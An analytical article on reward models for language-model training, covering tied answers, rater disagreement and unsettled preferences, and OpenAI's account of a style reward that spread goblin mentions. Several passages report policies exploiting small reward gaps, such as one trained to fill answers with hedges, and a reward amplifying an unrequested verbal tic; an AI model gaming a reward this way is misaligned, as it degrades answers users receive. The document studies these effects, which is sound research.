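The base model and the training data both affect the result in ways that are hard to predict. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. The best ones scored 62.4 on Ties with the first dataset, 56.0 with the second and 87.6 with both. The best models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.1, 71.1 and 76.4 respectively. Part of Qwen's jump with both datasets could be luck, since each figure comes from the best of several training runs, but the jump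 is large for a test of this size and nobody has explained it.

Ties scores from 2026 are harder to find because developers often leave that subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports *RewardBench 2* averages over the other five subsets. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also excludes Ties and, on the remaining questions, counts a tie for first place as an error. *IRPM* (2026) reports that its model gave equal scores to 8.2% of pairs and treats this as a sign that the model needs to discriminate better. Treating equal scores as a flaw makes sense for benchmarks in which one answer is always right, but it also gives developers a reason to remove ties that may have been correct.

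### What a perfect ranking leaves out

Viswanathan and colleagues ran the Ties test on four established reward models in June 2026. They also give the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, so either name is equally correct, but a Skywork reward model scored Strýcová at −1.7 and Hsieh at −8.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means 99.8% of raters would prefer the answer Strýcová. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles and is also a correct answer, scored −19.3, lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

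They propose measuring two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than a small tolerance ε. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other:

specificity = P( |r(x, A) − r(x, B)| ≤ ε, given that A and B are equally good )

To compare models with different scales, they rescaled the scores for each prompt and set ε at roughly a tenth of the spread. All figures in the table are percentages.

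| Reward model | Ties score | Accuracy check | Margin check | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 80.2 | 99.0 | 52.0 | 99.2 | 42.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.4 | 88.2 | 46.1 | 98.1 | 45.2 |
| GRM | 67.7 | 83.3 | 44.1 | 97.0 | 41.4 |
| ArmoRM | 49.4 | 68.6 | 20.6 | 93.3 | 35.4 |

Skywork V1 distinguished right answers from wrong ones on 99% of the prompts, but on about half of them its scores differed at least as much among the right answers as between right and wrong answers.

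A short calculation shows that these two results are compatible. Suppose answers come in distinct levels of quality whose scores are s apart, and each answer's score differs from its level's score by up to s/2 in either direction, with every amount equally likely. Then a better answer always outscores a worse one, and the model is perfectly accurate on any benchmark that asks only which answer is better. But two equally good answers score within a tolerance of εs of each other with probability ε(2 − ε), which is 19% when ε = 0.1. The model separates the other 81% of equal pairs, which an ordinary accuracy test can't detect.

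The specificity figures probably make the four models look worse than they are. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally bad, so a model loses specificity if it scores "pink" above "Tuesday" as a colour of the rainbow, even though many people would make the same distinction. The margin check ignores the spread among wrong answers, so it is a fairer test of the problem.

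### How training enlarges a small gap

Small gaps matter because policy training magnifies them. If a fraction p of raters prefer answer A to answer B and the reward model learns this exactly, the best possible policy has

odds of A over B = starting odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

If raters prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, and the policy starts out giving both equally often, then with β at 1 the trained policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the vote. When β is 0.1, the odds of A over B are 58 to 1. When β is 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their own training runs, the odds exceed 3,000 to 1, and even a 51 to 49 split becomes odds of more than 2 to 1. Real training usually stops well short of these limits but moves toward them.

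Some training algorithms also magnify a gap by rescaling it. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 and 2.06 become −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and so do scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Once a policy gets nearly every answer to a prompt right, the differences that remain are mostly between equally good answers, and the algorithm gives them as much weight as it would give large differences. Passing the margin check doesn't prevent this, because the check compares right answers with wrong ones and the batch no longer has any wrong ones.

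Viswanathan and colleagues tested how far a minor preference can spread. They trained reward models on pairs of answers. In most pairs, one answer followed the user's instructions and the other didn't, but both sounded equally confident. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, and the label favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then used these reward models to train policies with GRPO.

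When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, the policy at first followed instructions better, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Asked a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to leave, the policy answered early in training that it was a casino, possibly a nightclub or a bar. Later it inserted "possibly" into almost every clause. With 10% hedging pairs the decline was smaller, but correctness still fell. The labels did record a preference for hedging here, so this isn't an unlabelled distinction. The experiment shows that a preference can dominate a policy's answers even when it comes from a small share of the data and is unrelated to the main task.

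They address this by rounding off the scores. They run the reward model four extra times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then cluster answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and give each cluster a whole number as its reward, so answers in the same cluster get exactly the same reward.

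Clustering raised Skywork V1's specificity from 42% to 53% and lowered its discriminative ability from 99% to 97%. It raised GRM's specificity more, from 41% to 79%, but lowered its discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. Every model's score on the original Ties test fell (Skywork V1's from 80.2 to 69.8), mainly because a cluster with one right and one wrong answer fails the accuracy check. Some of these Ties figures look unreliable, because two models have a higher reported pass rate on margin than on accuracy, which the stated definitions don't allow.

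The policies did better than those scores suggest. In the hedging experiment, clustering reduced the hedging and preserved correctness. With the four real reward models, it improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three runs collapsed, and the uncertainty was very large. The benchmarks tested how well the policies did mathematics and followed precise instructions, so the results don't show whether they kept giving a wider range of correct answers.

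### Where raters choose opposite answers

Few prompts are as clear-cut as the rainbow one. More often, raters prefer different answers. This disagreement used to be invisible in public datasets because their developers used one rater per pair or merged several votes into a single label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained and released the individual votes behind two of these datasets.

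Four raters judged each of the 10,000 preference pairs in MultiPref. They could declare a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores in a pair serves as a vote. Zhang and colleagues call preferences diverging if raters chose opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 meet this definition.

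*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46% of MultiPref pairs have votes on both sides. On harmlessness alone, raters were unanimous on 87% of pairs. This could be because most ordinary questions produce two harmless answers, so it doesn't show that people agree about harm when it is present.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs to find out why raters disagreed, and labeled each pair with one or more of ten causes. Because a pair can have several causes, the percentages add up to more than 100.

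| Cause | What the answers differ in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reasonable reading of the prompt they follow | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise they assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether the request raises a safety concern | 16% | 0% |
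| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One helps, the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Both decline, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some raters may have missed | 14% | 24% |

Raters in MultiPref disagreed about which of two refusals was better four times as often as they disagreed about whether to refuse. If the sample is typical, the first kind of disagreement affects nearly 800 of the 10,000 pairs. In one example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer explains that Latinos, like anyone else, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologises and rejects the premise. A label that records only refusal or compliance would be the same for both answers, but a reward model gives them different scores. The HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements of this kind, perhaps because few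 of the dataset's prompts provoke refusals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from taste and interpretation rather than mistakes. The conclusion is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the raters. If a tired rater clicks the wrong button on a pair that differs in length, this method would probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The three researchers who classified the pairs also agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

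### As confident about disputes as about agreement

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every individual vote. For each test pair, they used the formula to predict what share of raters would prefer the answer the reward model scored higher. The table gives the average predicted shares.

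| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose against the majority | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

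On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels favored one answer slightly more strongly when raters disagreed than when they agreed, and it did so most strongly when raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

The figures for ties don't show that the model consistently favours one kind of answer. Because the measure follows whichever answer the reward model prefers, it can't fall below 0.5, and random errors in either direction raise it. A model with no systematic preference on tied pairs, whose gaps scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.9, would still average 0.66, almost exactly the MultiPref figure. To find a consistent preference, researchers would have to sort the tied pairs by some quality, such as length, and check whether the model's favourites usually have more of it. The difference matters because an unlabelled distinction affects the policy in the same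 direction on thousands of prompts, while a random gap affects it only on the prompt where it occurs.

The result for diverging pairs is harder to dismiss because it compares two groups of pairs. Training on every vote made the reward model less confident overall but did little to help it distinguish disagreement from consensus. Its average prediction on diverging pairs is 0.663, which may be about right, since the correct prediction is 0.75 when four raters split three to one and 0.5 when they split two to two. But its average is 0.669 on pairs where nobody voted for the other answer, which is far too low.

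*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a related weakness in a study with 25 human ratings per example. The scores of reward models, language models and language-model judges matched average human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because average ratings that are nearly equal leave little variation for any model to match.

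### Keeping the disagreement in the score

A single number can't record both how good an answer is on average and how much people disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed giving each answer a whole distribution of scores, and Zhang and colleagues developed a version that uses more of the information in the votes. Their model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores then has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of

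σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ·σ_A·σ_B

where ρ is a correlation that they set higher in training when more raters call the pair a tie. If the difference falls between −0.5 and 0.5, it counts as a tie. From 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction it counts as a slight preference, and beyond that as a significant one. Training adjusts the predictions to match the share of raters who gave each response.

Modeling the spread of the reward difference as well as its mean separates cases that an ordinary reward model can't. Suppose two answers have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call them equal. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call them equal and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers.

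Zhang and colleagues measured the improvement with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model's output ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as a prediction of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
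|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a public model built on Gemma 2 27B | 0.651 | 0.494 | n/a | n/a |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | n/a | n/a | 0.659 | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, predicting a distribution raised the AUROC for detecting disagreement by 0.16, to 0.615, with no loss of accuracy. The text of two answers therefore contains some information about whether people will disagree, and ordinary training fails to use it. But detection is still weak, since given one pair that raters agreed on and one they disagreed on, the model would pick the wrong one as the disputed pair nearly 40% of the time.

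A bell curve has a single peak, so it fits poorly when half the raters love an answer and half hate it. Wang and colleagues therefore built a reward model with a small diffusion network, the kind used in image generators, which can produce distributions of any shape. They drew 32 scores for each answer and checked whether the scores formed separate groups. When people's helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 37.6% of the model's distributions had separate groups. When some people gave low ratings and others gave high ones, 63.2% did. The model predicted a split more often when people disagreed, but it also predicted one for over a third of the answers on which people roughly agreed.

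A cheaper approach keeps the single score and changes how hard training pushes on each pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, as a stand-in for ten people. They converted the votes into a margin m, which is 1 if the votes are unanimous, 0.6 if they split eight to two, and 0 if they split evenly. The loss becomes

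loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

When the scores in a pair differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if raters disagreed about the pair and 0.69 if they were unanimous, so training pushes the unanimous pair's scores further apart. The method is called regularisation, which usually means restraining a model, but it mainly widens the score gaps in pairs that raters agree on. A contested pair has a margin of 0, which leaves its loss unchanged, so training still pushes its scores apart too.

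The researchers tested it on 150 pairs of answers. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared these estimates with the reward model's predictions. For prompts with several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On datasets the model hadn't trained on, it rose from 0.251 to 0.384, though that result comes from only 34 pairs. For prompts with one correct answer, it barely changed. These are modest gains on a small test, and the ten simulated votes came from one language model, so they may vary less than the votes of ten people, or vary differently.

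Training needs to include ties to pull contested scores together. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for video, argues that training only on wins and losses creates extreme scores that a policy then learns to exploit, and it adds a loss for tied pairs. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, observes that tied images often have opposite strengths, such as one following the instructions better and the other looking better. It turns each of these ties into two training examples with opposite labels. For a model with one overall score, the two opposite labels have the same effect as a tie, so the model has to score each quality separately to capture the strengths that cancelled out.

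Discarding pairs that raters disagree about can make a reward model less accurate and create new distinctions in what it rewards. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons of summaries. Agreement varied between pairs: 22 votes split 11 to 11 on one pair and all went the same way on another. The set with a natural range of agreement gave the highest accuracy, ahead of the set with the most agreement. The models also rewarded different qualities. Scores from the high-agreement model correlated best with whether a summary was factually consistent with its source (0.75, against 0.35 for the model trained on the natural range). Scores from the natural-range model correlated more strongly with coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and with the selection of important content (0.74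 against 0.51).

### When one answer has to win

There is a good argument that none of this matters much. A policy has to give some answer, and a person who asks for a colour of the rainbow loses nothing by always hearing "red". Even real disagreement can justify a decisive score. Suppose 60% of users want a long answer, 40% want a short one, and the policy can't tell who is asking. If it always gives the long answer, it satisfies 60% of them. If it gives the long answer only 60% of the time, to match the split, it satisfies 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

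Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that knowing about a disagreement helps far more when the system can do something other than choose an answer. When their reward model could skip the 30% of pairs it was least certain about, its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. When it had to choose every time, favouring answers with less uncertain scores raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

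The argument depends on four conditions. The people who lose must lose about as much as the others gain, which wasn't true of the students in the earlier example who needed to know about the Pell Grant. The policy must have no way to learn what a particular user wants, although users often say what they want or would if asked. No user can need variety, as someone who asks for twenty story ideas does. And the gap must stay confined to interchangeable answers, whereas in the hedging experiment a preference between equally correct answers grew until it made the answers worse.

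When people disagree about refusals, a developer may well want a decisive policy, such as refusing whenever a substantial minority thinks a request is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but point out that the reward model or judge may favour compliance instead. They had a language model judge pairs of answers from MultiPref that annotators disagreed about. When one answer complied and the other refused, it favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both refused, it favoured the one that suggested a solution 74% of the time and the one that clearly said the model couldn't help 22%.

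They also used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark that uses a language model as judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other model's answer in five.

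## Raters who have no settled opinion

When raters split evenly between two refusals, half may firmly prefer one and half the other, or most may have no view and pick one because the task requires a choice. If each person judges each pair once, both cases produce the same data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many responses come from people with no settled view, especially on questions about values. They want researchers to check whether a response reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's.

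Survey researchers ran into this problem long before RLHF. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) found that on some issues people's earlier answers barely predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers now call such an answer a non-attitude.

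### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, which are responses from people with no settled opinion, from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude carries no information about what a person values, so they would drop it from the training data or give it less weight.

A constructed preference is a judgement that someone puts together when asked, out of whatever the question brings to mind. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes this idea as a main theme of two decades of decision research. Part of the evidence is that equivalent questions can produce opposite rankings. People may choose gamble A over gamble B, yet put a higher price on B. Tversky and Kahneman found that describing a 90% survival rate as a 10% mortality rate also changes people's choices. Construction may explain some of Converse's results too. The political scientist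 John Zaller argued that people hold a mixture of conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from the ones on their minds that day. Their answers would then vary between interviews even if they had thought about the issue a good deal.

A measurement artifact comes from the rating task. A rater may misread the scale, skip the text or attach an unexpected meaning to a word. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so they could disagree even if they want the same things from an assistant. Asking them again wouldn't reveal the difference in meaning, because each could apply their own consistently.

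A genuine preference survives a delay and a change of wording, fits the person's related opinions and predicts what they do.

### Identical answers with different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these kinds of response in two existing datasets. The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Participants were encouraged to discuss values and controversies but chose their own topics, and they rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

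Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical material that the same person had rated more than once. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, and found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%). In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. They read these cases and sorted them by kind.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | One person's ratings |
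|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

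These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases and don't report how many identical answers received similar ratings. They also classified cases partly by content. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it, so it isn't surprising that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that category.

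The time between repeats is also unclear. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two answers from the same model side by side. A model can easily give the same reply to "Hello" twice, so some repeats may have been on the screen together. The task took 70 minutes on average, so most of the other repeats were probably within about an hour of each other, whereas Converse's interviews were two years apart.

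Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool, in which about 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The rate in this pool was about the same whether the prompts were identical or only loosely related, which suggests that the pool includes different answers to the same prompt. If so, in many of the "inconsistent" pairs, the rater simply scored a better answer above a worse one.

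### Two requests about a nuclear reactor

The second dataset concerns harm. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150, taking 64% from the three middle levels to find cases on which people would disagree. One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 from 0 to 100, according to how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. They saw only the requests, not any answers, so PluriHarms isn't the kind of data developers normally use to train a reward model.

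Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used text similarity to find seven pairs of related requests. They judged that three of the pairs differed only in wording. Across these three, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

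Some of the differences could reflect real opinions, because the requests weren't quite equivalent. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, one request included "without exploiting them" and the other included "detailed steps". For another pair, the researchers treated a stated safety purpose as a good reason for a lower rating. Ratings were much steadier when the requests were plainly harmless. Two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2, and only 5% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points.

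Inattention could also account for some of the swings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the raters had passed attention checks, but there were only three, and a rater who left one request in ten unread would pass all of them about 73% of the time.

Li and colleagues, who interpret disagreement in PluriHarms as a difference in values, have some evidence that the ratings aren't random. They had GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of 50 requests from ratings of the other 100. Its average error was about 25 points when it was given everyone's average ratings and about 20 when it was given that person's own. Random ratings wouldn't help predict one another, but part of the improvement may only reflect that some people rate everything higher than others do.

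### Leaving out half the raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters reverses the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of requests and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five requests, they calculated

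inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of their ratings were drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as they do across unrelated requests. The researchers then split the raters into two groups at the median ratio. The group with lower ratios rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other group. Leaving out either group moves the overall mean by only about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

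To measure flips, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of low-ratio raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels of high-ratio raters changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering out the high-ratio raters alone flips 17 requests, or 11%.

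Leaving out raters at random would flip some verdicts too, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many. Removing 50 of 100 raters at random typically changes the share who call a request harmful by about 5 percentage points, which can flip a verdict only when the vote is close. If those shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the 150 requests, about 6 verdicts would flip. If they were spread between 25% and 75%, as the focus on borderline requests might suggest, about 12 would. So 17 flips is probably more than chance would produce, though perhaps not by much. These estimates assume the researchers drew enough panels to find the majority view in each group. With a single panel of five from each, chance could flip about 32.

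The change in the mean is harder to attribute to chance, since removing half the raters at random would typically move it by only a point or two. The two halves do differ, but it's less clear that they differ in consistency.

Li and colleagues deliberately included mild and severe requests, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose one person rates five increasingly severe requests about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another rates all five 90. The first person's scores follow the severity but produce a high inconsistency ratio, while the second person's ratio is zero. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who distinguish degrees of harm and keep people who give a whole theme the same high score, which would also explain why the remaining raters are stricter. A better experiment would show raters the same requests twice, remove the raters who contradict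 themselves, and compare the result with that of removing the same number at random.

### Choosing the same answer twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has more direct evidence about ordinary preference pairs. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one answer that drew on personal information about them and one that didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for answers they had originally called much better and 59% for those called slightly better. Some of the changes may have been small, since participants could also say that the answers were about the same, which counted as a change.

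At least two situations would lead raters to make the same choice twice 68% of the time, and a single repeat can't distinguish between them. Raters might lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, which gives the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Or they might have firm views on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68%.

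The difference matters because a weak preference is useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. That person would make the same choice in two contexts only 62.5% of the time, so low agreement doesn't make the labels worthless.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their choice is reversed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. In 91% of the 200 cases, they did not point out the switch. One participant, who had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and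 accurate.

Wu sees this as evidence that raters construct their preferences. However, the second page showed only one answer, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches, so some may have noticed without objecting. Wu also didn't ask them to choose again. The experiment is better evidence that people can give confident reasons for a choice they never made, so a rater's explanation doesn't prove there was a settled preference behind the label.

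### When there is no opinion to match

If raters have never considered whether the insult or the danger is worse, they have no prior opinion for the reward model's gap between the two to match, and asking more people may not help. Imagine that 60% choose the insult when asked which answer is less harmful, but only 40% do when asked which answer they would rather an assistant gave. Asking ten thousand more raters would make both percentages more precise without showing which one to use. The first wording implies a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of the insult, and the second implies a gap of 0.41 against it. Policy training would magnify either gap, so the wording of the question could determine which answer users see.

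Asking raters a question can also create an opinion they didn't have before. Wu cites experiments in which people chose between two faces and were then shown the other face as their choice. Those who accepted the switch kept the new preference in later choices. A rater who says the danger is worse than the insult may similarly go on believing it, and would then give the same answer on a retest.

A reward model trained on random labels still draws distinctions. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of the pairs. Swapping half of the pairs removes all the information in the labels, yet the scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points in the smaller of two models. The average reward gap fell by half when Wu swapped about 16% of labels for that model and 33% for the larger one.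 If raters with no settled opinion choose at random, they give the wrong label half the time, so these rates correspond to having no settled opinion on roughly a third and two thirds of pairs.

Many comparisons don't have this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The ratings in PluriHarms fit this view, with averages of 92.0 for a few plainly harmful requests and 6.6 for a few plainly harmless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent responses would produce better reward models.

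A preference formed on the spot can still be a good one. Jurors aren't supposed to have an opinion about a defendant before the trial, and people don't generally trust the verdict less for that. A rater who has never compared an insult with a danger can still think about who might get hurt, how badly, and whether the harm could be undone. If the rater gives the same judgement later and when the question is reworded, developers have a decent reason to use it.

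Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that deliberation may settle some values people are undecided about, and Wu recommends asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. Neither tested whether these methods make judgements more stable. Deliberation can also push people towards whatever the organisers emphasise, so it would be worth running several separate groups to see whether they reach similar conclusions.

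### Asking again

The simplest way to test whether a rater has a settled opinion is to repeat the question later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. At 50 cents a judgement, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch most people who answer at random, though someone tossing a coin would still match their earlier choice on at least 14 of 20 repeats about 6% of the time.

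Rewording the question tests whether the answer depends on the wording, but the new version has to ask the same thing, which is hard to ensure. Ghafouri and colleagues rightly reject replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", but they accept replacing "harmful" with "dangerous", which could decide the result for the insult and the danger.

Reversing the order of the answers tests whether raters habitually pick one side. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, though nobody mentioned position as a reason. If each order is shown equally often, such a habit won't favour either answer overall, but finding out whose choices depend on the order requires showing the same person both.

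Raters should also be able to say "no preference" or "unsure". Some will use the option to save effort, so developers could offer it to a random half of the raters and compare the two groups. If votes are close to even when raters have to choose, but many raters take the option when they have it and the remaining votes are not close to even, then a minority probably has a real preference that the forced choices obscured.

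None of these tests will detect that two raters consistently mean different things by "harmful". To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the question.

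## OpenAI's reward for a playful style and the spread of goblins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins unprompted to a reward it had designed to encourage a playful, "nerdy" style. Nobody had asked for goblins or gremlins, and few people had probably formed an opinion on how often a chatbot should mention them, but answers that mentioned either tended to score higher under this reward. The habit then spread to answers that the reward had never applied to.

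OpenAI first measured the spread of goblins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time. A percentage rise is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since a word that goes from 4 answers in a million to 11 in a million has also risen by 175%.

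GPT-5.4 brought many more mentions of goblins in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Each personality had its own system prompt (a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation), and Nerdy's included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

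That doesn't yet show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language will produce some mentions of goblins anyway. But the number kept growing from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying the habit.

### The same task, with and without goblins

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to search the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex helped staff compare the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither. Comparing answers to the same task matters because answers to a question about fantasy novels, for example, might mention goblins more often and also receive unusual scores. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

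The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which answers with goblins scored higher, and it doesn't measure how much higher. It would have been 100% if they had scored just a hundredth of a point higher in every dataset. *OpenAI Blames Mis-Tuned Rewards for GPT 'Goblin' Habit*, on Particle.news, changed the figure to "76.2% of its dataset", which sounds as if the goblin answer won about three comparisons in four. OpenAI didn't publish the data needed to work out how often the goblin answer won, or by how much.

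The result is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with a lead in 16 of them. If each dataset were a coin toss, a lead in 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage in a larger audit would be even less likely. Chance is a somewhat more likely explanation if OpenAI picked this signal out of dozens.

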